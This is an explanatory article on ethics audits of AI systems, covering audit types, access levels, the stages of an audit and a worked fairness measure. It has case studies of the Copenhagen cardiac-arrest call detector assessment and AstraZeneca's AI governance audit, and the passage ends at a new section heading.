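# Ethics audits of AI systems: how they are done, what they find and what they change

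## What an ethics audit is and how one is carried out

An ethics audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated moral principles such as fairness, privacy or respect for human autonomy. It produces findings and usually recommendations. The system might be a chatbot, software that sorts job applications or a risk score that social workers consult. The auditors might be academics, accountants, journalists or the company's own staff. The organisation whose system or procedures they examine is called the auditee.

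Demand for such audits comes from the gap between what organisations promise and what they do. Companies and public bodies have issued many lists of principles for AI, and the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI are among the best known. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 such initiatives and repeats the complaint that their statements are vague and give nobody a way to hold the issuer to them. Ethics auditing is older than AI. *Ethics Auditing* (Schöppl, Taddeo and Floridi, 2022) looks back to business ethics, where people had already tried to audit the conduct of whole companies, with mixed success. One lesson it draws is that an audit needs both a technical and an organisational side.

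Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor must be independent of the auditee's day-to-day management, but does not supply the ethical values. On their account, an audit reveals the values a system already embodies and addresses what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires.

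Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, found another definition in the literature that starts from consequences. Auditors look for ways an algorithm harms people's rights and interests, then for the features that cause the harm. An auditor who works from a list of principles can miss a harm that isn't on it, but starting from harms still requires deciding which of them count.

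A legal compliance check measures a system against the law. An ethics auditor can still ask whether job applicants should know that software ranks them, even where the law permits it. The two kinds of review overlap, as Mökander (2023) concedes in *Auditing of AI*, because an unlawful system would rarely pass as an ethical one. An impact assessment made before a system is built is a forecast, usually written by people who work for the organisation that wants the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. That is stricter than common usage: the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) calls for findings and recommendations but no grade. An AI system can also do well in tests of accuracy and reliability but fall short of the principles its owner has declared. Raji and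 colleagues borrow the example of a power plant that produces electricity without trouble but pollutes the river.

### Who audits, what they examine and what they can see

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to sort job applications. If the chain's own audit staff examine the software, the audit is first-party. They can see a great deal and are close to the people who could fix a fault, but the public rarely learns what they found. An exception came in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. If the chain hires a consultancy or invites a university team, the audit is second-party. If a newspaper tests the software without asking permission, by sending in pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, the audit is third-party.

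Some people use these labels differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an older convention in which a second-party audit is one that a customer carries out or commissions, typically to check the terms of a contract, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent firm hired to do the audit. The supermarket's consultancy would count as a third party under that convention, so when a company announces a third-party audit, it helps to know who paid for it.

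Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit examines rules, roles and documents. At the supermarket, the auditor asks who may overrule the software and checks for a document naming that person. A technical audit examines data, code or outputs, for instance by running a thousand old applications through the software and comparing the results for women and men. A governance audit can miss bias in the software when the paperwork is good. A technical audit can detect that bias but may not show what caused it.

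Audits also differ in access, meaning what auditors can see. The newspaper sees only outputs, so it learns which of its invented applicants get an interview. The consultancy has access to documents and staff, so it reads the supplier's manual and talks to the recruiters. An auditor with access to the data, code and model can read the past applications used to train the software and inspect the program itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the outputs-only level "black-box" access and divides the rest a little differently, into white-box access (the model's inner workings) and outside-the-box access (documents, code, data and details of how the organisation uses the system).

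*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets access to a system's outputs as the minimum for an audit, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it. Casper and colleagues think that minimum is too low for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

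The newest evidence suggests that how much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that answer yes or no) to treat two groups unequally to varying, known degrees. An automated auditor then estimated the inequality. Given enough computing capacity, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting it see inside the classifier cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because this kind of inequality shows up in the outputs. In a second experiment, the developer cheated by passing off the classifier's response to one input as its response to another. The automated auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the yes-or-no outputs, and it improved as it saw more of the classifier's insides.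 The classifiers were tiny and artificial, so the direction of these results is a safer guide to real systems than the figures.

### From a principle to something checkable

Because no instrument measures fairness directly, the auditor has to turn it into a claim about a particular system that evidence could contradict. Laine and colleagues, following the European guidelines, distinguish substantive fairness (freedom from bias and discrimination, and equal opportunity) from procedural fairness (the ability to contest a decision and seek redress). For the supermarket, this gives at least two claims to test.

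One is that the software passes on women and men at about the same rate, and the evidence is its log of decisions. Say it handled 1,000 applications from women and passed on 240, and 1,000 from men and passed on 360. The selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who reach the next stage, is 24% for women and 36% for men. Goyal and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between two groups' average predictions, which for yes-or-no software is the gap between the selection rates:

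|0.24 − 0.36| = 0.12

Auditors also use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67. A gap near zero between the two rates would have supported the claim, but a gap of 12 percentage points across 2,000 applications is strong evidence against it. Across only 20 applications, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

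Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity is close enough, but they give no figure that would settle whether twelve points is too much. They hope that ethics will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Equal rates are also only one definition of fairness. Another compares only equally qualified women and men, and software can meet one definition while failing the other. Mökander and Floridi regard the choice between incompatible definitions as political, but the auditor can at least record which definition the audit used and why.

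The other claim is that a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision. The log of decisions can't help check this, so the auditor needs to find a written procedure, recruiters who know about it, and records of cases in which a second review changed the outcome. The claim still fails in practice if no applicant has ever heard of the procedure.

Auditors can take some of their measures from published research. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) is a review of the computing literature that screened 1,677 papers for measures of eleven common ethical principles and linked each measure it kept to specific hazards and harms.

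### The stages of an audit

In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published an audit framework with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They wrote it for a company's own auditors to use before a product launches. One of the paper's two worked examples is an invented photo-booth company that wants its camera to take a picture when the customer smiles. Outside audits tend to come later, when the system has already affected people, but outsiders can follow the same stages as far as their access allows.

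During scoping, the auditors decide the audit's purpose and which principles apply, but do little work on the system itself. The auditee provides its declared principles and a description of the product. The auditors then produce an ethical review of who is likely to be affected and how, and a social impact assessment of how severe the harms could be. An impact assessment can be part of an audit. For a photo booth, the worst case is mild, because the booth might only annoy some customers and fail to respond to others.

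The mapping stage, as Raji and colleagues describe it, focuses mainly on the people who build the system. The auditors list and interview them, and produce a stakeholder map, a diagram of the system and interview notes. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways something could fail and what would follow. This analysis also considers the people the system is used on. A smile detector, for example, will more often fail for autistic customers or people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. *Who Audits the Auditors?* goes further and recommends involving the people most at risk of harm directly in the audit.

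Next the auditors collect documents and check them against a list, recording any that are missing. The two most important are the model card, which describes how the developers made a model, what it is for and how it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which gives similar information about the data. If a document does not exist, the auditors may have the engineers write it after the fact. In the photo-booth case, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training pictures belong to people aged 45 or under, so even before testing there is reason to worry that the system may work less well for older customers.

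In the testing stage, the auditors use the list of failures to choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, and they record how the system handles them. They then make a risk chart that rates each risk high, medium or low according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. The smile detector works worse for groups that are scarce in its training data, which is a risk to the company's fairness principle, and its use of face data is a risk to privacy.

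In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles from the scoping stage and draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, the plan could include retraining on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off until the customer switches it on, and adding a notice about how pictures are stored. The other invented client wants software to screen for child abuse, where a missed case can end in a child's death and a false alarm can separate a family. Raji and colleagues think the company may have to halt or cancel that project.

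According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an audit report should give its scope, how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, and recommendations. The board may get the full text and the public a redacted version. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sense of the smallest workable audit. It allows one student, or a team of three or four, two to three weeks to audit a deployed system and write 3,000 to 5,000 words, with the risks sorted into critical, major and minor.

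Much of a report consists of flags, issues that the auditors mark as needing investigation or action, and of recommendations, which name the action. For the supermarket, a pair might read:

> Flag (fairness, high risk): In March the software put forward 24% of the women and 36% of the men who applied for warehouse work. The company has no document that explains the difference. Recommendation: The company should stop automatic rejections for warehouse jobs until the supplier has found the cause. The head of recruitment should report new selection rates within 60 days.

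The flag is not yet a finding of discrimination, because more of the women may have applied for shifts that were already full. The recommendation names a person and a date so somebody can later check whether it was carried out.

The follow-up check is the least developed part of an audit. The 2020 framework ends with a remediation plan for the audit team and the leadership to review, and none of its five stages includes a later check by the auditors on whether anyone carried out the plan. Mökander and Floridi want auditing to be continuous, partly because some systems keep changing after they are tested. A follow-up should at least produce a dated record of which recommendations the auditee adopted and which it refused.

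### Why audits might help, and why they might not

According to Mökander, ethics auditing rests on three ideas. The first is that regular procedure and openness improve governance. For example, if auditors ask every year who approved a piece of software, somebody has to be able to answer. The second is that early scrutiny prevents harm, because it finds faults before they hurt many people. The third is that auditors independent of the auditee make more objective and professional assessments. The second idea fits audits before launch much better than audits of systems that have run for years, where an auditor can at most end the harm sooner.

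Critics often worry that an audit gives a system credibility without changing it. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. The sociologist Mona Sloane has argued that AI audits are toothless and may do damage by making harmful systems look legitimate. Supporters of auditing share some of these concerns. Raji and colleagues warn internal auditors against slipping into "reputation management", and Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, write that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They consider external audits better, but only with credible standards, which they doubt the industry can write for itself.

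An honest audit can also fail because, as Mökander and Floridi point out, the auditee may have enough power to leave an exposed flaw uncorrected. In 2023 Mökander judged that empirical research had not yet confirmed the claims of either auditing's critics or its supporters. Settling whether auditing worked for a particular system requires a record of what the auditors flagged and what the owner then changed, withdrew or left as it was.

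## An academic panel assesses a cardiac-arrest detector in Copenhagen

In autumn 2020 the ambulance service in Copenhagen began using software that analyses calls to the emergency number, 112, and alerts the dispatcher when a call resembles one about a cardiac arrest. A panel of philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists and engineers assessed it jointly with the researchers at the service who had commissioned it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports ten ethical issues, nine conflicts between values and five recommendations. It also describes how the panel arrived at them, so a reader can trace a single concern from a workshop to a recommendation.

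### The software and the evidence for it

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, and the chance of survival falls by about 10% with each minute of delay. Because the patient is unconscious, the dispatcher has to work out what has happened from someone else's answers. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through resuscitation while the ambulance is on its way. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, but they miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests. They get little practice, because arrests make up only about 1% of calls and each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year.

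A start-up called Corti built the software. One part turns speech into text. Another, a classifier, calculates from the words so far how likely a cardiac arrest is, and updates the figure every second. If a caller says that the patient is unconscious, the probability rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, the probability passes a threshold and an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can act on the alert or ignore it, and the software never displays a message that there is no cardiac arrest. An earlier version also used background sounds, because some patients gasp in a distinctive way after their heart stops. Passing buses and scraping chairs set it off too, so the developers restricted it to words.

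The panel could draw on two studies, both by the ambulance service's own researchers and their colleagues. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, while theirs was 54. But only 20.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

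Out of 100 alerts, then, about 21 concern a real cardiac arrest and 79 do not. The share is so low mainly because arrests are rare. Among 10,000 calls there are about 85 arrests, and the software recognises 71 of them. It also raises an alert in 2.7% of the other 9,915 calls, which makes 268 false alerts:

71 / (71 + 268) ≈ 0.21

An alert with those odds is a good reason for a dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing, but a poor reason to treat the question as settled. Blomberg and colleagues therefore proposed using it to caution dispatchers and advised against letting the software send ambulances by itself.

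The other study was a randomised trial on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever the software detected a possible arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compares 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .15). They were also no faster with the alert. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

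| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised, 2014 recordings | 84.1% | 72.4% |
| Share of alerts or suspicions that were correct, 2014 recordings | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Share of arrests recognised, live calls in the trial period | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of alerts or suspicions that were correct, live calls in the trial period | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software worked about as well on live calls as on recordings, but dispatchers did no better with it than without it. The servers were also too small, so a quarter of the calls during the trial went unprocessed. Nobody measured whether more patients survived. The service's researchers told the panel that doing so would have taken about eight years in one city. In January 2021 Blomberg and colleagues wrote that such a tool needed further consideration before being introduced in clinical practice, although their own ambulance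 service had been using it since the previous autumn.

### How the panel worked

The panel used Z-Inspection, a method that a group of computer scientists began developing in late 2018. They had set out to assess a real system against the European Union's ethics guidelines. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recall in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that the group could judge the technology but not the medicine or the ethics, so it brought in people who could.

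An expert group set up by the European Commission had published those guidelines in April 2019. The group starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these it draws seven requirements, each with its own sub-requirements:

- human agency and oversight (people keep their role in decisions)
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
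- transparency (people can understand the system and trace its decisions)
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability (somebody answers for the outcomes, and people can raise concerns)

The guidelines are not binding, although the EU's AI Act builds on them. Zicari and colleagues found them hard to apply as they stand, because they are not adapted to any particular field and the accompanying checklist does not cover how a system changes over time.

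Before choosing the experts for a Z-Inspection, the organisers check whether any of them stands to gain from the result, directly or indirectly. They also disclose any conflict of interest that comes to light later. For Copenhagen they recruited philosophers, cardiologists and other clinicians, public health researchers, legal scholars, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives. They should ideally have included dispatchers too, because the main puzzle was why dispatchers had gained nothing from the alerts. Vetter and colleagues later acknowledged that their teams had also lacked experts in human behaviour and user interface design.

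Next the panel wrote socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses a system, on whom, for what and in what setting. In workshops, the service's researchers presented the software and the experts questioned them. The panel listed what each party wants from an emergency call. The caller wants easy-to-follow instructions, the dispatcher wants correct information, and the family wants to know that everyone did everything possible. The vendor wants profit and a good reputation.

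At one of these workshops, the panel heard that the software missed more arrests when the caller did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Dispatchers can often handle such calls because some of them speak English or German.

The experts first described their concerns in their own words, working in four separate groups (ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; machine learning) so that no single view could sway everybody. The concern about language became a flag that the training data probably did not cover "relevant differences in languages, accents, and voice patterns" and that the outcomes might be unfair. Such flags were easy to find, and Zicari and colleagues write that the hard part was to stop looking for more.

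To end its discussion, each group had to translate its flags into the terms of the EU guidelines. The language flag went under the principle of fairness, then the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and then the sub-requirement to avoid unfair bias. The whole panel merged the four groups' lists in a workshop. Vetter and colleagues report that experts from different fields often assigned similar issues to quite different requirements. They also found the four principles too coarse and the sub-requirements too numerous, and settled on the seven requirements as the most practical level.

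The panel then looked for conflicts between values, which it called tensions, and sorted them into three kinds. A true dilemma would arise in any AI system built for the same problem, a dilemma in practice comes from the features of this particular system, and a false dilemma can be resolved with a known technical remedy. The panel described the language flag as a tension between fairness and accuracy, because the software may be accurate on average and still discriminate against minorities, and classed it as a true dilemma.

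That label is doubtful. If the trouble comes from training data with too few accents, better data could make the software both fairer and more accurate, so the conflict would exist in this system but not in every possible one. The panel's own advice supports this doubt, since it recommended that the developers choose training calls that represent the whole population, or else give dispatchers a rule or a warning for calls that the software handles badly. According to Vetter and colleagues, extra data collection is the usual advice for a dilemma in practice, while the owner of a system with a true dilemma should acknowledge the trade-off and explain its choice. The panel classed eight of its nine tensions as true dilemmas, and an owner could easily read that label as permission to leave things as they are.

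The panel postponed verifying the claims behind its flags to a later paper. The other remaining step in the method was monitoring after the recommendations, called "ethical maintenance". For the language flag, that could mean counting each year how many arrests the software misses among callers with different first languages.

Such a count would have helped in 2021 too, because the flag rests on a remark in a workshop. Zicari and colleagues give no figures for missed arrests by language or accent, and the data they received did not include ethnicity. They also describe the training data inconsistently, writing in one place that the developers trained the software only on Danish and in another that Swedish and English speakers were well represented. Blomberg and colleagues set out in 2019 to find groups of callers whom the software or the dispatchers served badly, but they did not break the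 calls down by language.

They did record whether the caller could reach the patient. When the caller was at the patient's side, the software recognised 571 of 654 arrests (87%) and the dispatchers 508 (78%). When the caller had no access to the patient, the software recognised only 19 of 44 (43%), but the dispatchers recognised even fewer, 11 (25%). The software's results for a group of callers therefore need to be compared with the dispatchers' results for the same group. For callers with an accent, the software might also do worse than usual but still better than the dispatchers, or the dispatchers might do better because a human may understand an accent that the software can't. In principle, a dispatcher is no worse off than before if the software misses an arrest, but a dispatcher who correctly suspects one might see no alert and begin to doubt that judgement.

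### What else the panel flagged

The panel could not establish what dispatchers were supposed to do with an alert, including whether they should defer to software that recognises more arrests than they do and whether they had to give reasons if they refused. Even accounts of the trial differ: Blomberg and colleagues write that a dispatcher who heeded an alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once, but Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were instructed to ask again about consciousness and breathing.

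The panel argued that if the software recognises more arrests than dispatchers do, more people will die if dispatchers can overrule it, but forcing dispatchers to obey it would take away human control. As a rough estimate from the trial, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests over the 16 months if they had heeded every alert. The service would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest, and some of those ambulances would have been needed elsewhere.

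The panel was also concerned about explainability, because the dispatcher sees an alert but not the words that triggered it. It suspected that this had contributed to a lack of trust, and recommended a technique that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. It also considered other reasons why the alerts changed so little, including their appearance and fatigue from false alarms. When four alerts in five are false, a dispatcher may have good reason to discount them, even with better explanations.

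The panel classed only one tension, over consent, as a dilemma in practice. The dispatchers in the trial had agreed in writing to take part, but patients and callers had not, and callers did not know that software was analysing their words. The regional ethics committee had waived the need for ethical approval. An unconscious patient cannot give permission, but the panel pointed out that comparable studies in the United States and Britain often consult the community beforehand or seek consent afterwards.

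The software's legal status was also unclear. It had no CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the EU. The panel thought the software very likely counted as a medical device and would certainly need the mark under the EU regulation that applied from May 2021. The panel did not examine whether the service had complied with the law. It relied on the service's word and recommended asking the Danish authorities.

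The other flags dealt with privacy, cyberattacks, the harm from false alarms, the lack of diversity in the trial, and whether the software was useful at all. The panel's other two recommendations were to involve patients and callers in redesigning the software, and to study how the dispatcher's questions affect its output. None of the five recommendations has a deadline. A more serious omission is that the panel did not advise the service to suspend the software until a trial showed a benefit, even though it knew that the software had not measurably helped dispatchers.

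Most of these flags are questions, but other people can easily repeat them as conclusions. The panel wrote that the software "may suffer" from security weaknesses. DataEthics.eu's *Paper: How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Practice*, an online summary of the assessment, states that the data "was not adequately protected". The panel had done no security test that could support that statement.

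### The cost of keeping the vendor out

The organisers kept Corti out of the assessment because it had a commercial interest in the result. They had no direct contact with the company and signed no confidentiality agreement with it. The panel had access to documents and staff, and it received an anonymised table of results from the trial, which it used to reproduce the published figures. The model was Corti's property, so the panel could neither inspect it nor train a copy.

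Corti replied in December 2021, in a comment that DataEthics.eu added to its summary. Lars Maaløe, Corti's chief technology officer, passed on a list of errors found by the company's doctoral students. The panel had repeatedly written "language model" where it meant the speech recognition model. In Corti's software, the language model is a smaller component that corrects spelling in the transcript. The panel had also cited a research paper as a description of the cardiac-arrest detector, but the paper described a different tool, which locates questions in a recording. The panel had also remarked that nobody could explain why the software understood some calls in English but not others. Corti answered that it had designed the software only for Danish, and that any correct alert on an English call was luck.

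The errors of terminology and citation are embarrassing in a technical assessment, but none of the panel's flags depends on them. Corti's reply about English calls, if anything, supports the panel. The service takes calls in several languages but was using software that its maker intended for one, and the panel had recommended warning dispatchers about such cases. Corti also wrote that its technology had worked better in the trial than on the old recordings. The share of arrests recognised did rise, from 84.1% to 85.0%, but the share of alerts that were correct fell from 20.9% to 17.8%.

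Zicari and colleagues made at least one mistake in their assessment of Corti. They note that fewer than one in five alerts was correct and attribute this to "low sensitivity". But sensitivity is the share of real arrests that the software recognises, and it was high. The number of false alarms depends on how rare arrests are and on specificity, the share of calls without an arrest that the software does not flag. A reader who took "low sensitivity" literally might ask the developers to lower the alert threshold, which would produce even more false alarms.

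The organisers had good reason to deny the vendor, Corti, a say in the findings, but they could still have let it correct the facts. They could have sent Corti the technical description without the flags and published the company's comments next to their own replies. This would have taken a few weeks and removed most of the errors. Vetter and colleagues still defended the exclusion in 2023. In some assessments they pass all questions to the vendor through the system's owner, which protects the panel from pressure but leaves it dependent on the owner's technical understanding.

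### An independent self-assessment

Zicari and colleagues describe their team as independent and their work as a "self-assessment" conducted jointly with the main stakeholder. Both descriptions are partly true. The experts came from outside and took no money from the ambulance service. But Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the service's software project, and his colleague Helle Collatz Christensen co-authored the panel's report, and all the authors approved the final text. They also co-authored both studies that the panel used as evidence. Under the labels used earlier, this was a second-party audit in which the auditee helped to write the findings.

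The service was hardly neutral about the software. According to slides from Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority responsible for the service, the idea came up at a meeting in March 2016, when Corti was a new company, and the service and Corti had worked together since then. The service's researchers declared no conflict of interest with Corti, and the company had no influence on the design or conclusions of the 2019 study. Even so, people who have spent five years on a project usually want it to succeed. Vetter and colleagues noticed in several assessments that owners tended to control the account of how their system would be used. They now ask owners to make precise claims and provide evidence for each.

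Still, the owners do not seem to have softened the Copenhagen report. In it, the panel states that the trial found no benefit, questions the ethics committee's waiver and doubts the software's legal status. The owners' participation also gave the panel information that an outsider could hardly have obtained, such as the workshop remark about dialects and the story of the buses and chairs. Zicari and colleagues admit that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice, but they trust that any organisation that volunteers for an inspection will be open to change. Vetter and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that owners may have reasons to ignore the results or withhold information, and that the problem of getting owners to act is still unsolved.

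### What a panel of volunteers can manage

By 2023 the Z-Inspection group had assessed four medical systems and one for environmental monitoring. The first was a device that predicts the risk of heart disease. The philosopher James Brusseau, who later helped lead the Copenhagen work, drew lessons from that evaluation in a 2020 essay. The case was small, and Vetter and colleagues cite the essay when they note that a team with fewer than about ten issues can merge them by hand.

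The method became harder to use when the group assessed software that helps radiologists judge lung damage in COVID-19 patients. More than 40 experts raised over 50 issues. Doctors, ethicists and engineers described the same problem in such different terms that no one person could keep track of the overlaps. The group wrote a program that compared the wording of the issues and put similar ones together, and people then settled the final list. Vetter and colleagues now advise a team of 10 to 20. Their suggested team of 15 includes three specialists in the field, three technical experts, two lawyers, two ethicists and two representatives of the owner.

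A larger team does have advantages. When the group helped design a tool for detecting skin cancer, two experts disagreed about its purpose, and both had good arguments. As a result, the developers reconsidered the tool's main goal, which a checklist would probably not have prompted them to do.

The experts are unpaid and take part as volunteers or as part of their research. This removes one motive for pleasing the owner, but it limits what a panel can attempt. Vetter and colleagues report that the quality and quantity of contributions varied, and that they could not find enough qualified people to review code, test security or deliberately attack the systems. The panels' findings therefore come mostly from documents, interviews and discussion. With these methods, a panel can notice that nobody has defined a dispatcher's duties, but it cannot find out how often a detector fails for callers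 with an accent.

The environmental case was a government pilot in the Dutch province of Friesland, which ran from May 2022 to January 2023 and examined software that uses satellite images to monitor the condition of heathland. The group combined its own method with an assessment of fundamental rights that the Dutch parliament wanted to make compulsory for public bodies. Unfair bias is less of a concern here than in emergency calls because the software assesses land rather than people. Vetter and colleagues took the case as a sign that the method works outside medicine, though one pilot is weak evidence for that.

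### What became of the software

The ambulance service kept the software. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects whose title means "Artificial intelligence benefits patients", describes it as permanent decision support and reports plans to extend it to strokes, heart attacks and COVID-19. In the entry, headlined "Artificial intelligence saves more lives", the service's director, Freddy Lippert, says the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. He was also an author of the trial, in which dispatchers with the software did not recognise significantly more. The entry refers to publications in scientific journals but leaves out that result.

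The catalogue does not mention the panel either, but it appeared in the same year as the panel's report and may have gone to press first. An undated page by Corti calls the Copenhagen project a success that opened the way to further uses, though Corti, as the vendor, has an interest in saying so. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still uses the detector as its example of medical AI that gives no explanations, but it relies on the older studies and so does not show whether this is true of the current version. It is unclear whether the service retrained the software, added explanations or obtained a CE mark.

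Seattle's fire department began using Corti's technology on all medical emergency calls in December 2023. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did not tell the public and that the city did not review the technology under its surveillance ordinance. The Seattle model may differ from the one in Copenhagen, but it has raised similar concerns. *Tech officer* (2026), an article from EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports that a 2019 memo had warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and that the department did not address the warning before it began using the technology. In November 2026 experts were calling on Seattle to suspend the technology until it had been publicly evaluated. The Copenhagen panel had concluded five years earlier that independent experts should be able to assess such a system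 before it goes into use.

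## A professional auditor reviews AI governance at AstraZeneca

In the last quarter of 2021, the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca paid an outside firm to check whether it was following its own principles for AI. Unlike the Copenhagen panel, which had assessed one piece of software, the firm assessed a company with about 76,000 employees and no complete list of its AI systems. It did not test any of those systems. Two researchers from Oxford watched the process from inside. Their account, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), is mostly about the practical difficulties of auditing a large company.

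### Five principles and a year of preparation

AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. In November 2020 its board published five principles, under which AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Agreeing on them had taken more than six months of consultation with executives, developers and outside experts.

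AstraZeneca's business areas run largely independently, so the company let each one set up its own procedures as long as they fitted the principles. It also took four company-wide steps, the last of which was the audit. A compliance document broke each principle down into commitments. An online playbook guided staff through developing, testing and deploying a system, and summarised the regulations for different uses. A new AI resolution board reviewed high-risk uses, while an internal advisory service answered questions and monitored projects.

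Some of the commitments in the compliance document are still hard to check. Under fairness, AstraZeneca says it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can ask how a team chose its data, but the document doesn't define how inclusive a dataset must be, and a team that tries to use inclusive data and fails has still kept the commitment. The commitment to match governance to a system's risk is easier to audit, because the auditor can compare a project's risk class with the reviews it went through.

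### What the auditors did

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and the outside firm carried it out. Under the labels used earlier, this was a second-party audit because AstraZeneca hired the firm and the results were for the company's own decision-makers, though Mökander and Floridi call the firm an independent third party.

The audit had two parts. In one, the auditors reviewed governance across the company to see whether the rules, roles and processes were sound and complete. In the other, they reviewed selected projects that developed or used AI in depth, to see whether the teams followed those processes. For both, they interviewed staff and read sample documents. They asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. One auditor told the researchers that the useful information came from "listening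 to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful moments came when auditors and in-house experts discussed how best to measure a property of a particular model.

The auditors did not review source code or datasets in detail and did not test any model's outputs, so even the "in-depth" reviews were governance audits of single projects. This surprised some employees. One complained that the meetings dealt only with basic assumptions and complete paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

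Mökander and Floridi defend auditing a company's processes because those processes shape its future systems as well as its present ones, and because auditing them requires less access to proprietary material. The first is a good reason to begin with governance, since a missing approval step can affect every project. The second is a weaker reason here, because AstraZeneca was the client and could have shown the firm its in-house models under a confidentiality agreement.

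### What the researchers could see

Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral student supervised by Luciano Floridi, describes the fieldwork more fully in his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). He observed the company's research data office for 12 months, joined its weekly meetings, read its working documents and sat in while the auditors questioned staff. He also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once, and took notes instead of recording the interviews. He found interviewees by snowballing, or following one contact to the next, so their remarks show that somebody held a view, but not how many others shared it.

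AstraZeneca funded Mökander's studentship, though the university administered and paid out the money. He writes that the company also had a public-relations interest in being associated with research on responsible AI. Managers and developers often asked him for advice, for instance on which systems the audit should cover. He declined to give opinions but pointed them to sources. He and Floridi later wrote a second article, *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), with three AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the company's governance programme.

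A non-disclosure agreement with the auditor allowed Mökander to attend the meetings but prevented him from publishing the firm's name. Readers know only that it is a leading professional services firm, so they can't look up its experience with AI or find out whether it sells AstraZeneca other services. Mökander and Floridi describe the difficulties they observed themselves but do not reproduce the firm's findings and recommendations, so readers can't follow a flag to a recommendation as they can in the Copenhagen report.

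The study's unflattering details are probably accurate, since a company that pays for research has little to gain from readers learning that some of its staff had never heard of its rules. Mökander and Floridi's claim that the audit gave AstraZeneca "valuable feedback" calls for more caution, because they do not say what the feedback was. The choice of company also matters, because companies that let a researcher watch may well be more confident in their governance than those that don't. Mökander had considered a German car maker, but it planned a purely internal audit and he had no comparable way to get access.

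### Nobody could list the systems

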